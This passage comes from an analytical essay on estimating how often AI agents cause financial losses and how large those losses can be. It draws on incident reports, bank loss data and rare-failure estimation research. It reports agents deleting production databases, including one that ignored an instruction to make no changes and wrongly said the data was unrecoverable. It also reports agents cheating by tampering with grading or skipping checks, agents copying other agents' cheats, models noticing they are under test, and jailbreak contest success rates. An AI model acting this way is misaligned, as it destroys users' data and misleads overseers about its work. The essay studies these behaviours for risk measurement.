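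Public databases recorded the event quickly. AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates it to April 24. The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) mentions "significant data loss" and the deletion of all backups. It looked that way at first, but Railway had another backup. Anyone estimating severity from such entries would need to check whether the loss lasted.

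The recovery may not be typical either. Crane's post about the deletion drew more than 6.8 million views. Earlier that April, another Railway customer had lost a database volume, and an employee replied in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through this route was immediate and permanent. It is unclear whether an agent was involved. But if publicity helps victims get their data back, recovery rates based on well-known incidents will be too high.

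In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told it to make no changes. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it. An agent's own account is therefore poor evidence of how large a loss is.

Money that has gone to someone else is harder to recover than a deleted database. McLemore and Mihov mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost hundreds of millions of dollars within an hour in 2012 because of a glitch in an automated trading algorithm. The algorithm was ordinary software, not an AI agent, but this case may be a better guide to how much an agent with authority to trade or pay could lose than two deleted databases that were restored.

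### Flags, legal duties and insurance claims

Banks could find their AI losses if they marked them. Deloitte's *CTRL + Operational Risk* describes an "AI/ML" flag in ORX's category system, which a bank can attach to any type of event that involves AI. The bank then doesn't have to decide whether a manipulated agent is a fraud problem or a software problem.

It is less clear how far the AI flag has been applied in the pooled loss data. Guidance from ORX (2023) covers AI and machine learning, and ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2025) includes flags for risks that cut across categories. But when ORX announced the flags for its loss data, its examples were climate, cyber, resilience and third-party risks. ORX's *The power of a common language* reports that members have completed a first round of submissions under the new categories and that the data is still partial. Even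 complete data would put losses from a credit-scoring model and losses from an agent that pays invoices under the same AI flag.

Legal duties to report AI incidents mostly concern much larger harms. California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models and to incidents such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or violations of fundamental rights. Banks in the EU must also report major IT incidents under a separate law, DORA, whether or not AI was involved. A $5,000 payment to the wrong supplier would not normally have to be reported under any of these laws.

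Insurers check the amount of a loss before they pay, which makes their claims files more reliable than press reports. But the files cover few losses. In the 2008 bank survey, the median bank received insurance money for 2.1% of its losses, so a record of payouts would have missed about 98 of every 100. When insurance did pay, it typically covered about three quarters of the loss.

### Banks that invested in AI

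Bank records can at least show whether AI and losses have been correlated. McLemore and Mihov studied 36 large US bank holding companies, which held about 82% of the industry's assets, from 2010 to 2018. They measured each bank's investment in AI by the share of its employees with AI skills, which earlier researchers had worked out from resumes and job postings. They compared this share with the operational losses the banks reported to the Federal Reserve.

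Banks whose AI staffing was one standard deviation higher had 24% higher losses relative to their assets. For the median bank, this came to about $12 million a quarter. Extreme losses were also 22% to 30% more frequent. The link was weaker at banks with strong risk management, though that comparison covers only 17 of the banks.

A bank with high losses might hire AI staff to reduce them, which would produce the same pattern. In 2010, before AI became popular with businesses, some banks already employed many science and engineering graduates from universities strong in AI research, which made it easier for those banks to hire AI specialists later. McLemore and Mihov used these ties to predict AI staffing, and higher predicted staffing still went with higher losses. The argument fails if the ties affect losses in some other way, for example because the same banks build more complicated trading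 systems. The result held when McLemore and Mihov adjusted for the universities' general strength in computer science and several other differences. That makes a causal effect fairly plausible, although 36 banks is a small sample.

The study provides much less evidence about agents. Its data end in 2018, before companies used agents built on language models, and "AI" at a bank then mostly meant models that predicted fraud or credit risk. The study counts AI staff and doesn't trace any particular loss to an AI system. The increase in losses came from external fraud, client-related cases and system failures. For process errors, the category that would include an agent's mistaken payments, the link was positive but not statistically significant. There may be no effect, or the sample may have been too small to detect one.

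The most useful finding may be that losses rose about a year after a bank increased its AI staff and that the effect then faded. McLemore and Mihov interpret this as the cost of getting used to new systems. If agents follow the same pattern, a record from the first year would overstate later losses. But a company that replaces its model every few months may never get past the adjustment period.

McLemore and Mihov also suggest that hidden costs such as operational losses could partly explain why earlier research found no sign that AI made companies' operations more efficient. They don't measure what the banks gained from AI, so nobody can tell from their figures whether the extra $12 million a quarter was worth paying.

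### A loss record for agents

A company can start with the fields banks use and add ones specific to agents. The last column shows how much of the record one could fill in for PocketOS, one of the better-documented cases.

| Field | What to enter | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Model and setup | Exact model version, tools, permissions, instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, with a full-permission token |
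| Episode | Role, customer, link to the log | Routine coding task in a test environment |
| Action | What the agent did and how hard it was to undo | Deleted a storage volume, with no undo for the customer |
| Outcome | Loss or near miss | Loss |
| Cause | Mistake, manipulation, bad instructions or unknown | Mistake |
| Common cause | A label shared by all losses with the same origin | None known |
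| Controls | Which checks failed and which worked | No confirmation step; off-site backup worked |
| Dates | Action, discovery, accounting, recovery | April 24; data back by April 27 |
| Gross loss | All costs before recoveries, and who paid them | Unknown |
| Recoveries | Amount or data recovered, and from whom | Data restored by Railway |
| Staff time | Hours spent on repair | Unknown |
| Other harm | Harm without a price, such as leaked records | About 30 hours of disruption for rental companies |
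| Status | Provisional or final, and who confirmed it | Railway confirmed the recovery |

The field for a common cause lets an analyst decide whether an agent's repeated errors are one event or several, which the bank rules leave ambiguous. Laycock counts repeated mistakes from one flawed product as a single event but several errors by the same employee as separate events. A model resembles both the product and the employee. If 20 wrong payments come from one bad instruction, they share a label and an analyst can count them as one event. If they have only the model in common, they are 20 events. When nobody knows whether the payments are linked, the company should list them separately and add a label later if it finds a link.

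The record needs to include the exact model version, because a provider can update a model without changing its name. It also needs the agent's permissions and instructions, since a model that may be harmless with read-only access can cause ruinous losses with a token like the one at PocketOS.

None of these fields is enough to compute an error rate. For that the company needs a second table, with a row for every month, role and model version, including those without any losses. Each row should contain:

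- the number of episodes
- the number of actions with side effects, by type
- the number of payments and their total value
- the share of actions that a person reviewed beforehand
- the share of episodes that someone checked for errors afterwards

Teams can easily forget to record what share of their episodes they checked. A team that checks 1% of its episodes will usually find fewer errors than a team that checks all of them, even if the first team's agent is worse.

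Both tables have to cover the same activity. ORX applies this rule to banks, so a member that doesn't report its US losses must also leave out its US income. If an agent pays invoices and answers emails, but the company records only payment errors, the emails shouldn't count toward exposure.

Suppose the company's old model caused 10 losses in 100,000 episodes last year, and its new one has caused five in 10,000. The new model's loss rate is one in 2,000, five times the old model's rate of one in 10,000. A manager who sees only the number of losses might conclude that the new model is twice as safe.

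## Estimating how often harmful actions happen

A company can estimate an agent's error rate by dividing the number of losses by the number of episodes, but the estimate can be far off when losses are few. Five losses in 10,000 episodes suggest a rate of one in 2,000, yet the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 6,200 to one in 860. The estimate is even less reliable when there have been no losses, because it is then zero, which is hard to believe of any agent that can make payments.

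### What a clean record shows

Suppose the invoice company tests its agent on n payments and none of them is harmful. If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians stop taking a value of p seriously once it would make the record less than 5% likely, so the highest plausible rate solves

> (1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is the *rule of three*: after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For a company that pays 1,000,000 invoices a year, the rule gives these limits:

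| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Harmful payments a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 300 |
| 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 20 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Ten thousand tests is about ten times as many as METR runs to measure a time horizon. Even if the agent made no harmful payments in those tests, the result would not rule out 300 a year. At $5,000 or more each, 300 harmful payments would cancel out at least three quarters of the $2 million that the agent saves.

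An agent whose true error rate is at the limit of one in 50,000 payments would make an average of three harmful payments in the larger test of 150,000, and would have only a 5% chance of making none. A single failure raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the company would then need about 237,000 tests to support the same claim. An agent must be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing without a failure. One that errs once in 500,000 payments would do so about three times in four.

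Seeing no failures in a test does not mean the failure rate is zero. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow task) an open model, Qwen3-8B, to compare secret codes without leaking information. In 2,000 runs, neither the original nor the fine-tuned model typically fails, so the rule of three gives both the same upper limit on the failure rate, one in 667, and these runs can't show whether the training helped. A few hundred thousand runs showed that it did.

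The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. If a company runs 100 test invoices 100 times each, it learns a lot about those invoices but little about others. Repetition is still useful because models with similar scores on a few runs of the same safety prompts can fail at quite different rates over many runs, as Broadwater (2026) found in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. But Broadwater warns that if repeated answers are correlated, the usual formulas understate the uncertainty.

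Tests also count only the failures that someone notices. If the company's checks miss half of all harmful payments, 10,000 tests with no detected failures are consistent with up to 600 harmful payments a year instead of 300. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own test runs. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

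### Updating the estimate with live payments

Once the agent is at work, its live payments soon outnumber any test. The company can combine them with what it believed beforehand. A simple way is to express the starting guess as an imaginary record of a harmful payments in b, and then add the k harmful payments it has seen in n real ones:

> estimated rate = (a + k) / (b + n)

This is the standard Bayesian answer when the guess follows a gamma distribution and the errors arrive independently at a constant rate.

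Suppose the company's tests suggest one harmful payment in 10,000, and it gives this guess about as much weight as a record of two harmful payments in 20,000. In the first month the agent makes 80,000 payments and none is harmful. The estimate becomes 2/100,000, or one in 50,000, where simple division would give zero. If the whole first year brings 20 harmful payments in 1,000,000, the estimate is 22/1,020,000, or about one in 46,000, and the starting guess hardly affects it.

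The weight given to the guess matters a great deal in the first month, though. A company ten times as confident in the same guess would write it as 20 in 200,000, and after 80,000 clean payments its estimate would still be one in 14,000. There is no correct weight, but I expect most companies to overrate their tests, so a light weight seems safer when the tests look good and a heavier one when they look bad.

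Counting near misses makes the estimate more precise. Two losses in a year are compatible with a long-run average of 0.2 to 7 a year, a 30-fold range. If the company also counts 18 harmful payments that a reviewer stopped, it has 20 errors, which are compatible with an average of 12 to 31 a year, less than a threefold range.

Counting errors in live use works well for errors that happen 20 times a year. For an error that happens once in ten years, the company would wait decades for a decent estimate and bear the cost of every error it counted. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate how often rare failures will happen before they occur.

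### Forecasting from the riskiest test queries

A test can be informative even when nothing goes wrong, because some inputs bring a model closer to failure than others. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it might answer the same query safely 999 times and harmfully once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of the harmful answer, here 0.001, the query's *elicitation probability*. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast how high they will get in a much larger deployment:

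1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). A higher score means a riskier query.
2. Take the ten highest scores. If the test has M queries, assume that a share i/(M + 1) of all possible queries would score above the i-th highest.
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in n would exceed, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment.

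The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, which also helps estimate the sizes of losses. For many distributions, the highest values become rarer in the same regular way, and Jones and colleagues argue that these scores should too.

In an invented example, a test of 1,000 queries gives a line on which the score rises by 0.69 for every tenfold increase in queries:

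| Number of queries | Score of the riskiest query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | −1.53 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.83 | 1 in 10 |

Every query in the test looks harmless, but in a million queries the company should expect one on which the model fails 10% of the time.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most of the experiments, they computed the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less compute than sampling thousands of answers. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the test sizes they tried, some as small as 100 queries, 72%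 were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

A company's charge depends on the sum of the probabilities of harm over all its payments, not just on the riskiest query. If ten invoices in a million each have a 50% chance of causing a harmful payment and the rest each have a one-in-a-million chance, the company should expect about six harmful payments a year, five of them from those ten invoices. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all queries, which is closer to that sum. Their forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. With an error of that size, a company that should expect 20 harmful payments a year could forecast 400, or one.

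Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors come from. They split the forecast error for the riskiest query into three parts:

- *Noise* comes from the luck of which queries end up in the test. With a line through ten scores, it makes the forecast too high on average.
- *Curvature* is the failure of the true scores to follow a straight line. If they climb faster than the line, the forecast is too low.
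- *Missing inputs* are rare kinds of query that deployment contains and the test doesn't. If they are riskier than the rest, the forecast is again too low.

Inputs missing from the test are probably the most worrying for an agent. Suppose one invoice in 50,000 comes from a supplier that has just merged with another, and the agent pays the wrong company every time. A test of 1,000 invoices has a 98% chance of containing no such invoice, in which case the line fitted to the test results describes only the other invoices. A year of live work would contain about 20 invoices from merged suppliers, each ending in a harmful payment.

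Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on real user prompts, and the forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models. They took prompts marked as toxic from a public collection of chats and scored them by the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about eight times as many. The forecast was about 60 times too low, with the riskiest prompts in the larger set far above the forecast line. An earlier version of the work, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, had described forecasts that are too high, a safer kind of error, as the typical case.

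The test used toxic prompts and a crude measure of harm, so it doesn't show that forecasts for payments would also be too low. But both causes of the low forecasts could easily arise with invoices. A company would be wise to use such a forecast only to raise its estimate, not to lower it.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast is accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks rarer. They tested it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

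### Making failures common and correcting for it

An agent can also fail rarely on an ordinary input because its words are sampled at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. In their most likely answers, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

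Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. *Importance sampling* needs fewer because it samples from an altered model that fails often, and then gives each failure a weight to correct for the alteration:

> weight = probability of the output from the original model / probability of the same output from the altered model

Suppose the invoice agent can go wrong in two ways on a certain invoice, and an evaluator runs an altered agent 1,000 times:

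| Wrong output | Original agent | Altered agent | Weight | Times seen | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the wrong supplier | 15 in a million | 6% | 0.00025 | 60 | 0.015 |
| Pays the wrong amount | 5 in a million | 4% | 0.000125 | 40 | 0.005 |

The weighted totals add up to 0.02. Dividing by the 1,000 runs gives 0.00002, or one in 50,000, which is exactly the original agent's failure rate. Getting a decent estimate by counting the original agent's failures would have taken hundreds of thousands of runs.

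The method is correct on average, but a single test can mislead. Suppose that in 10 out of a million runs the agent also pays an invoice twice, and that the alteration does not change how often this happens. The true combined rate is then 30 in a million. In 99 of 100 tests the evaluator will see no double payment and estimate about 20 in a million, which is a third too low, with no sign that the estimate is wrong. In the remaining test a double payment turns up with a weight of 1, and the estimate jumps to about 1,020 in a million.

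The main difficulty is finding an altered model that fails often and in all the same ways as the original. Angell and colleagues take the difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, and add it to the model's activity as it writes. They then blend this altered model with the original to keep the two close. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

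In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrain the model to make the failure common, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. For events rarer than one in 10 million, this was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in the setting they could verify best, even with training included. But the events in that setting were simple, such as the presence of certain words. The estimates were also still rough. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, a typical bad case was off by a factor of about 16.

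Another approach is to measure failures where they are common and extrapolate to where they are rare. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blend the word-by-word predictions of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that no longer refuses harmful requests, and find that the logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original model's share rises. If the blend fails 10% of the time when that share is 40%, 1% at 60% and 0.1% at 80%, extending the line gives an estimate of 0.01% for the original model alone.

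This method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling and also beat importance sampling. However, the comparison measured how well each method separated prompts on which the model fails at least once in 100,000 runs from prompts on which it never does, so a method can do well and still get the rates wrong. Pernice and Aranguri also say that the straight line is only an observation and may not hold elsewhere.

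Reichherzer and colleagues estimate failure rates by taking a model before and after safety training and pushing its predictions in the opposite direction from the training until failures are common. They then need only one batch of runs, because they can calculate how quickly the failure rate changes from the word probabilities within each failure. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. With about 1,000 labeled runs, the method estimated rates of around one in 100,000, near the range the invoice company cares about. Reweighting was more accurate than following the trend when failures took a single form. But following the trend avoided the largest errors when failures took several forms that the altered model didn't always reproduce, as with the double payments.

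Some estimators return exactly zero when their search finds no input that triggers the failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, try to avoid this by *splitting* one rare event into stages. If a failure has five stages and one in ten cases passes each stage, its probability is one in 100,000, but an evaluator can estimate each one-in-ten step from a modest sample. In tests on tiny models, their method usually did best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. For a company deciding whether to give an agent access to its bank account, underestimates are probably much worse than overestimates.

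None of these methods is ready for pricing the work of a long-running agent. In importance sampling, an output's weight is the product of one factor per token (a word or part of a word). If each factor is 1.1, the weight is about 14,000 after 100 tokens and about 10^41 after 1,000, so a single run could dominate the estimate. Agents often write many thousands of tokens in an episode. The methods that alter or blend models also need access to a model's parameters or its full word probabilities. A closed model's developer has this access but its customers don't, so a large customer could reasonably ask the developer for such estimates.

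### From the test to live work

Even a precise test result may not carry over to live work. Most of the experiments above concern single answers, while an agent takes many steps, each of which adds to its chance of doing harm. Live tasks may also be harder than test tasks. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 leading models tasks with tools and possible shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that grades the work. Some tasks were separate, and others were chained to imitate longer runs. Models that almost never took the shortcuts on standard tasks did so more often on harder ones. Simple changes that made the shortcuts more difficult to take reduced their use by 88%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%. A company that changes its agent's tools or safeguards therefore needs a new estimate.

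Agents also behave differently in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with over 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. A company that tests one agent alone and then runs ten that share their notes could badly misjudge how often they cheat.

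A difference in the mix of inputs can matter just as much. Suppose the invoice agent errs on one routine invoice in a million, but on one in 1,000 when a supplier has changed its bank details. If such changes make up 0.1% of the test invoices, the error rate in testing will be about one in 500,000. If they make up 2% of live invoices, the same agent will have a live error rate of about one in 48,000, roughly ten times higher. The company can correct for this by estimating a rate for each kind of invoice and weighting each rate by that kind's share of live invoices, but only for the kinds it has thought of. Small differences in wording may matter too. Angell and colleagues found that rephrasing a request, with no intent to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

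The agent may also recognize that it is in a test. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* describes coding tests in which Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. This could bias the error rate in either direction, because a model might be more careful if it believes someone is watching or take more liberties if it believes no real customer can get hurt. Tests that closely resemble the company's own systems should reduce the problem, but the company can only really check the error rate against live records.

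Attackers create a different gap because they keep trying until something works. The security startup Gray Swan holds public contests in which people try to make AI models break their rules. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that participants in a November 2026 contest succeeded in 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. At 0.3%, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

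For manipulation, the right exposure is the number of attacks, not the number of invoices. If the invoice company faces 2,000 attempts a year and 0.3% succeed, it should add six harmful payments to the 20 that its agent makes by mistake. But once criminals learn that an attack pays, they may try it 20,000 times, and they will start with the versions that worked.

### Why a cheating rate is not a loss rate

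Gray Swan also tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant of a scenario runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the grading, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. The results in early December 2026 included:

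| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In a test with 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% could easily be luck. But 62.8% is too far from 0.8% to be luck, so a single estimate for "AI agents" in general would be of little use.

Some of this cheating would cost money in real work. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. But an agent that tampers with its own grading in a test may cause no loss outside the test. A cheating rate also leaves out honest mistakes, such as misreading an account number and paying the wrong supplier, which may be the company's most common source of loss.

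Reports from users also suggest that most misbehavior does little damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI model sorted the reports by severity: about 41% involved no real damage, 38% a recoverable loss, 17% a real cost to recover, and 3% irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and reporting bias probably inflates the share of severe cases. The collection doesn't show how much people used agents overall, so it can't show how often agents misbehave.

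To turn a cheating rate into a loss rate, the company would need to know how often its agent gets a chance to cheat and how often cheating costs money. Suppose a chance arises on one invoice in 1,000, or 1,000 times a year, and one cheat in 30 causes a loss. An agent that cheats on 0.8% of those chances would cause a loss about once in four years, while one that cheats on 62.8% would cause about 21 losses a year. The tracker measures neither assumed number, so a company can use its results to help choose between models, but not to calculate how much to subtract from the agent's output.

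### Starting again after a model update

Each of these estimates applies to only one version of a model. Gray Swan's reports on two Google models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon, are dated six days apart, and one model cheated more than twice as often as the other. The invoice company needs about 55 days to make the 150,000 payments that could show a rate below one in 50,000. If it switches models every two months, it will have to start counting again within days of finishing.

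A company that switches to a new model can use the old model's record as a starting guess and give it less weight, for example a tenth. If the old model made 20 harmful payments in 1,000,000, the company would count that as two in 100,000. If the new model then makes four harmful payments in its first 80,000, the estimate is 6/180,000, or one in 30,000. The estimate would be one in 45,000 with the old record at full weight and one in 20,000 without it. The weight is a judgment, and it should probably be lower than a tenth when the new model comes from another developer or has new permissions.

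The company can also let the new model draft payments for the same invoices while the old one still makes the actual payments. When the two disagree, an employee checks which is right. This gives the company a record of the new model's errors before any of them can cost it money. Errors that both models make on the same invoice will go unnoticed, though, and these may be common if the models learned from similar data.

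## Estimating how large the losses can be

A company that expects its agent to make 20 harmful payments a year still has to estimate what they will cost. The $5,000 in the invoice example is only a minimum, and one bad payment could cost more than the other 19 together. Many banks had the same problem with their own losses and used the *loss distribution approach*, which models the number and size of losses separately and then combines them into a distribution of total yearly losses.

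### Simulating a year of losses

The easiest way to combine the two is by simulation, according to Shevchenko (2009), in *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk*. For the invoice company it would work like this:

1. Draw the number of losses for one imaginary year. The usual choice is a Poisson distribution, which applies when losses occur independently at a constant average rate. With an average of 20, the draw might be 17.
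2. Draw a size for each of the 17 losses from the severity distribution.
3. Add up the 17 sizes to get the year's total.
4. Repeat this for at least 100,000 imaginary years.
5. Sort the totals. The 100th largest of 100,000 is the 99.9% yearly loss, which the company exceeds in only one year in 1,000.

Only about 100 of the 100,000 simulated years lie beyond the 99.9% mark, and chance could easily make that number 80 or 120. With heavy-tailed losses, this variation can move the result by 15% or 20%, so simulating ten million years would be safer.

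Supervisors chose the 99.9% level for banks that calculated their own capital requirement, an option they have since withdrawn. *The Quantitative Modeling of Operational Risk* (Degen, Embrechts and Lambrigger, 2007) calls this level the most critical constraint on banks' models, because a bank had to estimate a one-in-1,000-year loss from a few years of data.

A bank did the calculation for each combination of business line and event type and, in the simplest version, added up the 99.9% losses. Rachev, Chernobai and Menn, in *Empirical Examination of Operational Loss Distributions*, warn that the sum may be too high because it assumes that all the bad years coincide. The sum is usually too high, but it can be too low when the tails are very heavy.

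### Severity in the invoice example

The simulation needs a severity distribution. A simple one with a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. With a minimum loss of $5,000, it is

> P(loss > x) = (5,000 / x)^a

The exponent a is the *tail index*, and a smaller value means a heavier tail. With a = 2, a loss is a quarter as likely to exceed $20,000 as to exceed $10,000. With a = 1, it is half as likely.

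The average loss is $5,000 × a/(a − 1), but only if a is above 1. At a = 1, a loss ten times as large is one-tenth as likely. Losses between $10,000 and $100,000 then add about $11,500 to the average, and each further tenfold range adds the same amount, so the average is infinite.

The table compares three values of a, with 20 harmful payments a year in each case:

| Tail index a | Median loss | Largest loss in a typical year | Average loss | Expected yearly loss | 99.9% yearly loss |
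|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $7,100 | $27,000 | $10,000 | $0.2 million | $0.7 million |
| 1.25 | $8,700 | $74,000 | $25,000 | $0.5 million | $13.8 million |
| 1.1 | $9,400 | $106,000 | $55,000 | $1.1 million | $40.6 million |

The 99.9% loss is three times as high in one of the last two rows as in the other, but a manager could hardly tell the two apart from a year of ordinary experience. Most years' accounts would also understate the expected loss. With a = 1.1, about 94% of years have no loss above $1 million, and in those years the company loses about $450,000 on average. The other 6% of years raise the overall average to $1.1 million.

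### The single-loss approximation

The 99.9% losses in the table come from a shortcut that needs no simulation. When losses are heavy-tailed, an extremely bad year is usually bad because of one huge loss, not because of many moderate ones. The chance that the year's total exceeds some large amount x is therefore close to the chance that a single loss exceeds x. For large x, that chance is close to the expected number of such losses:

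> P(yearly total > x) ≈ 20 × (5,000 / x)^a

Setting this equal to 0.001 gives (x / 5,000)^a = 20 / 0.001 = 20,000, so

> 99.9% yearly loss ≈ $5,000 × 20,000^(1/a)

With a = 2, the square root of 20,000 is about 141, and the result is about $707,000. Shevchenko credits the use of this *single-loss approximation* in operational risk to Böcker and Klüppelberg. The approximation leaves out the year's other losses. Adding their average cost raises the result for a = 2 from $0.7 million to about $0.9 million, but raises the other two results by less than 4%.

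The shortcut is accurate only at very high quantiles of a heavy-tailed loss distribution. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) compares it with exact results. In an example with a relatively heavy tail, the shortcut approaches the exact answer at very high quantiles, where a bell-curve approximation is poor. In another example, the shortcut is very inaccurate.

In this formula, uncertainty about the severity of errors, represented by a, affects the estimated loss much more than uncertainty about their frequency. The company's 20 errors in a year were compatible with a long-run average of 12 to 31 a year. With a = 1.25, that range puts the 99.9% loss between about $9 million and $20 million.

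### What a few dozen losses reveal

The standard estimate of the tail index is

> estimated a = number of losses / sum of ln(loss / 5,000)

Suppose the company has recorded 60 harmful payments in three years and estimates the tail index, a, at 1.25. The 95% confidence interval for a runs from 0.95 to 1.59, so the 99.9% yearly loss could be anywhere from $2.6 million to about $160 million. After only one year and 20 losses, the range would be from $1 million to over $2 billion. The company would need about 270 losses to distinguish a tail index of 1.25 from one of 1.1 with reasonable confidence, which would take more than 13 years.

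Expert judgment can make the estimate more stable. *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (2009) simulates losses with a tail index of 4 and compares the standard estimate with one that also uses an expert's guess of 5. The combined estimate fluctuates less when there are few losses. But the guess carries the same weight as 23 losses, and the expert also assumes that the tail index is at least 2, which excludes the two worse rows of the invoice table.

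If the invoice company estimated 1.25 from 20 losses and gave equal weight to a guess of 1.0 based on bank data, its combined estimate would be about 1.11. The 99.9% loss would rise from $13.8 million to about $37 million. The combined estimate would be steadier from year to year, but mostly because the guess doesn't change.

The company also has the amounts of the million invoices its agent handles in a year. If the agent pays a genuine invoice to the wrong supplier, the company can't lose much more than the amount of the invoice. If mistakes are no more likely on large invoices than on small ones, the invoice amounts are much better evidence about the size of such losses than 20 past errors. They don't help estimate losses from payments that a fraudster invents.

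### Fitting only the tail

Real losses seldom follow one formula from the smallest to the largest. An agent might often pay small invoices twice and very occasionally send a large sum to a fraudster, and the many double payments are poor evidence about the size of the frauds. Extreme-value theory, which the previous section used to forecast the riskiest test queries, allows an analyst to model the large losses alone. For many distributions, the amount y by which a loss exceeds a high threshold u approximately follows a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

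> P(loss > u + y, given that loss > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β is an amount of money. The shape ξ is one divided by the tail index, so a larger shape means a heavier tail. If the shape is 1 or more, the average is infinite. The analyst chooses a threshold, finds the shape and scale that best fit the losses above it, and multiplies the formula by the share of losses that exceed the threshold. Below the threshold, the analyst can use the recorded losses as they are.

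Moscadelli (2004), in *The modelling of operational risk*, fitted such tails to the losses from the Basel Committee's 2002 survey, after pooling the banks by business line. The shapes were:

| Business line | Shape ξ | Tail index a | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate finance | 1.19 | 0.84 | infinite |
| Trading and sales | 1.17 | 0.85 | infinite |
| Retail banking | 1.01 | 0.99 | infinite |
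| Commercial banking | 1.39 | 0.72 | infinite |
| Payment and settlement | 1.23 | 0.81 | infinite |
| Agency services | 1.22 | 0.82 | infinite |
| Asset management | 0.85 | 1.18 | finite |
| Retail brokerage | 0.98 | 1.02 | finite |

Payment and settlement is probably the business line closest to an invoice agent's work, and it has a heavier tail than any row of the invoice example.

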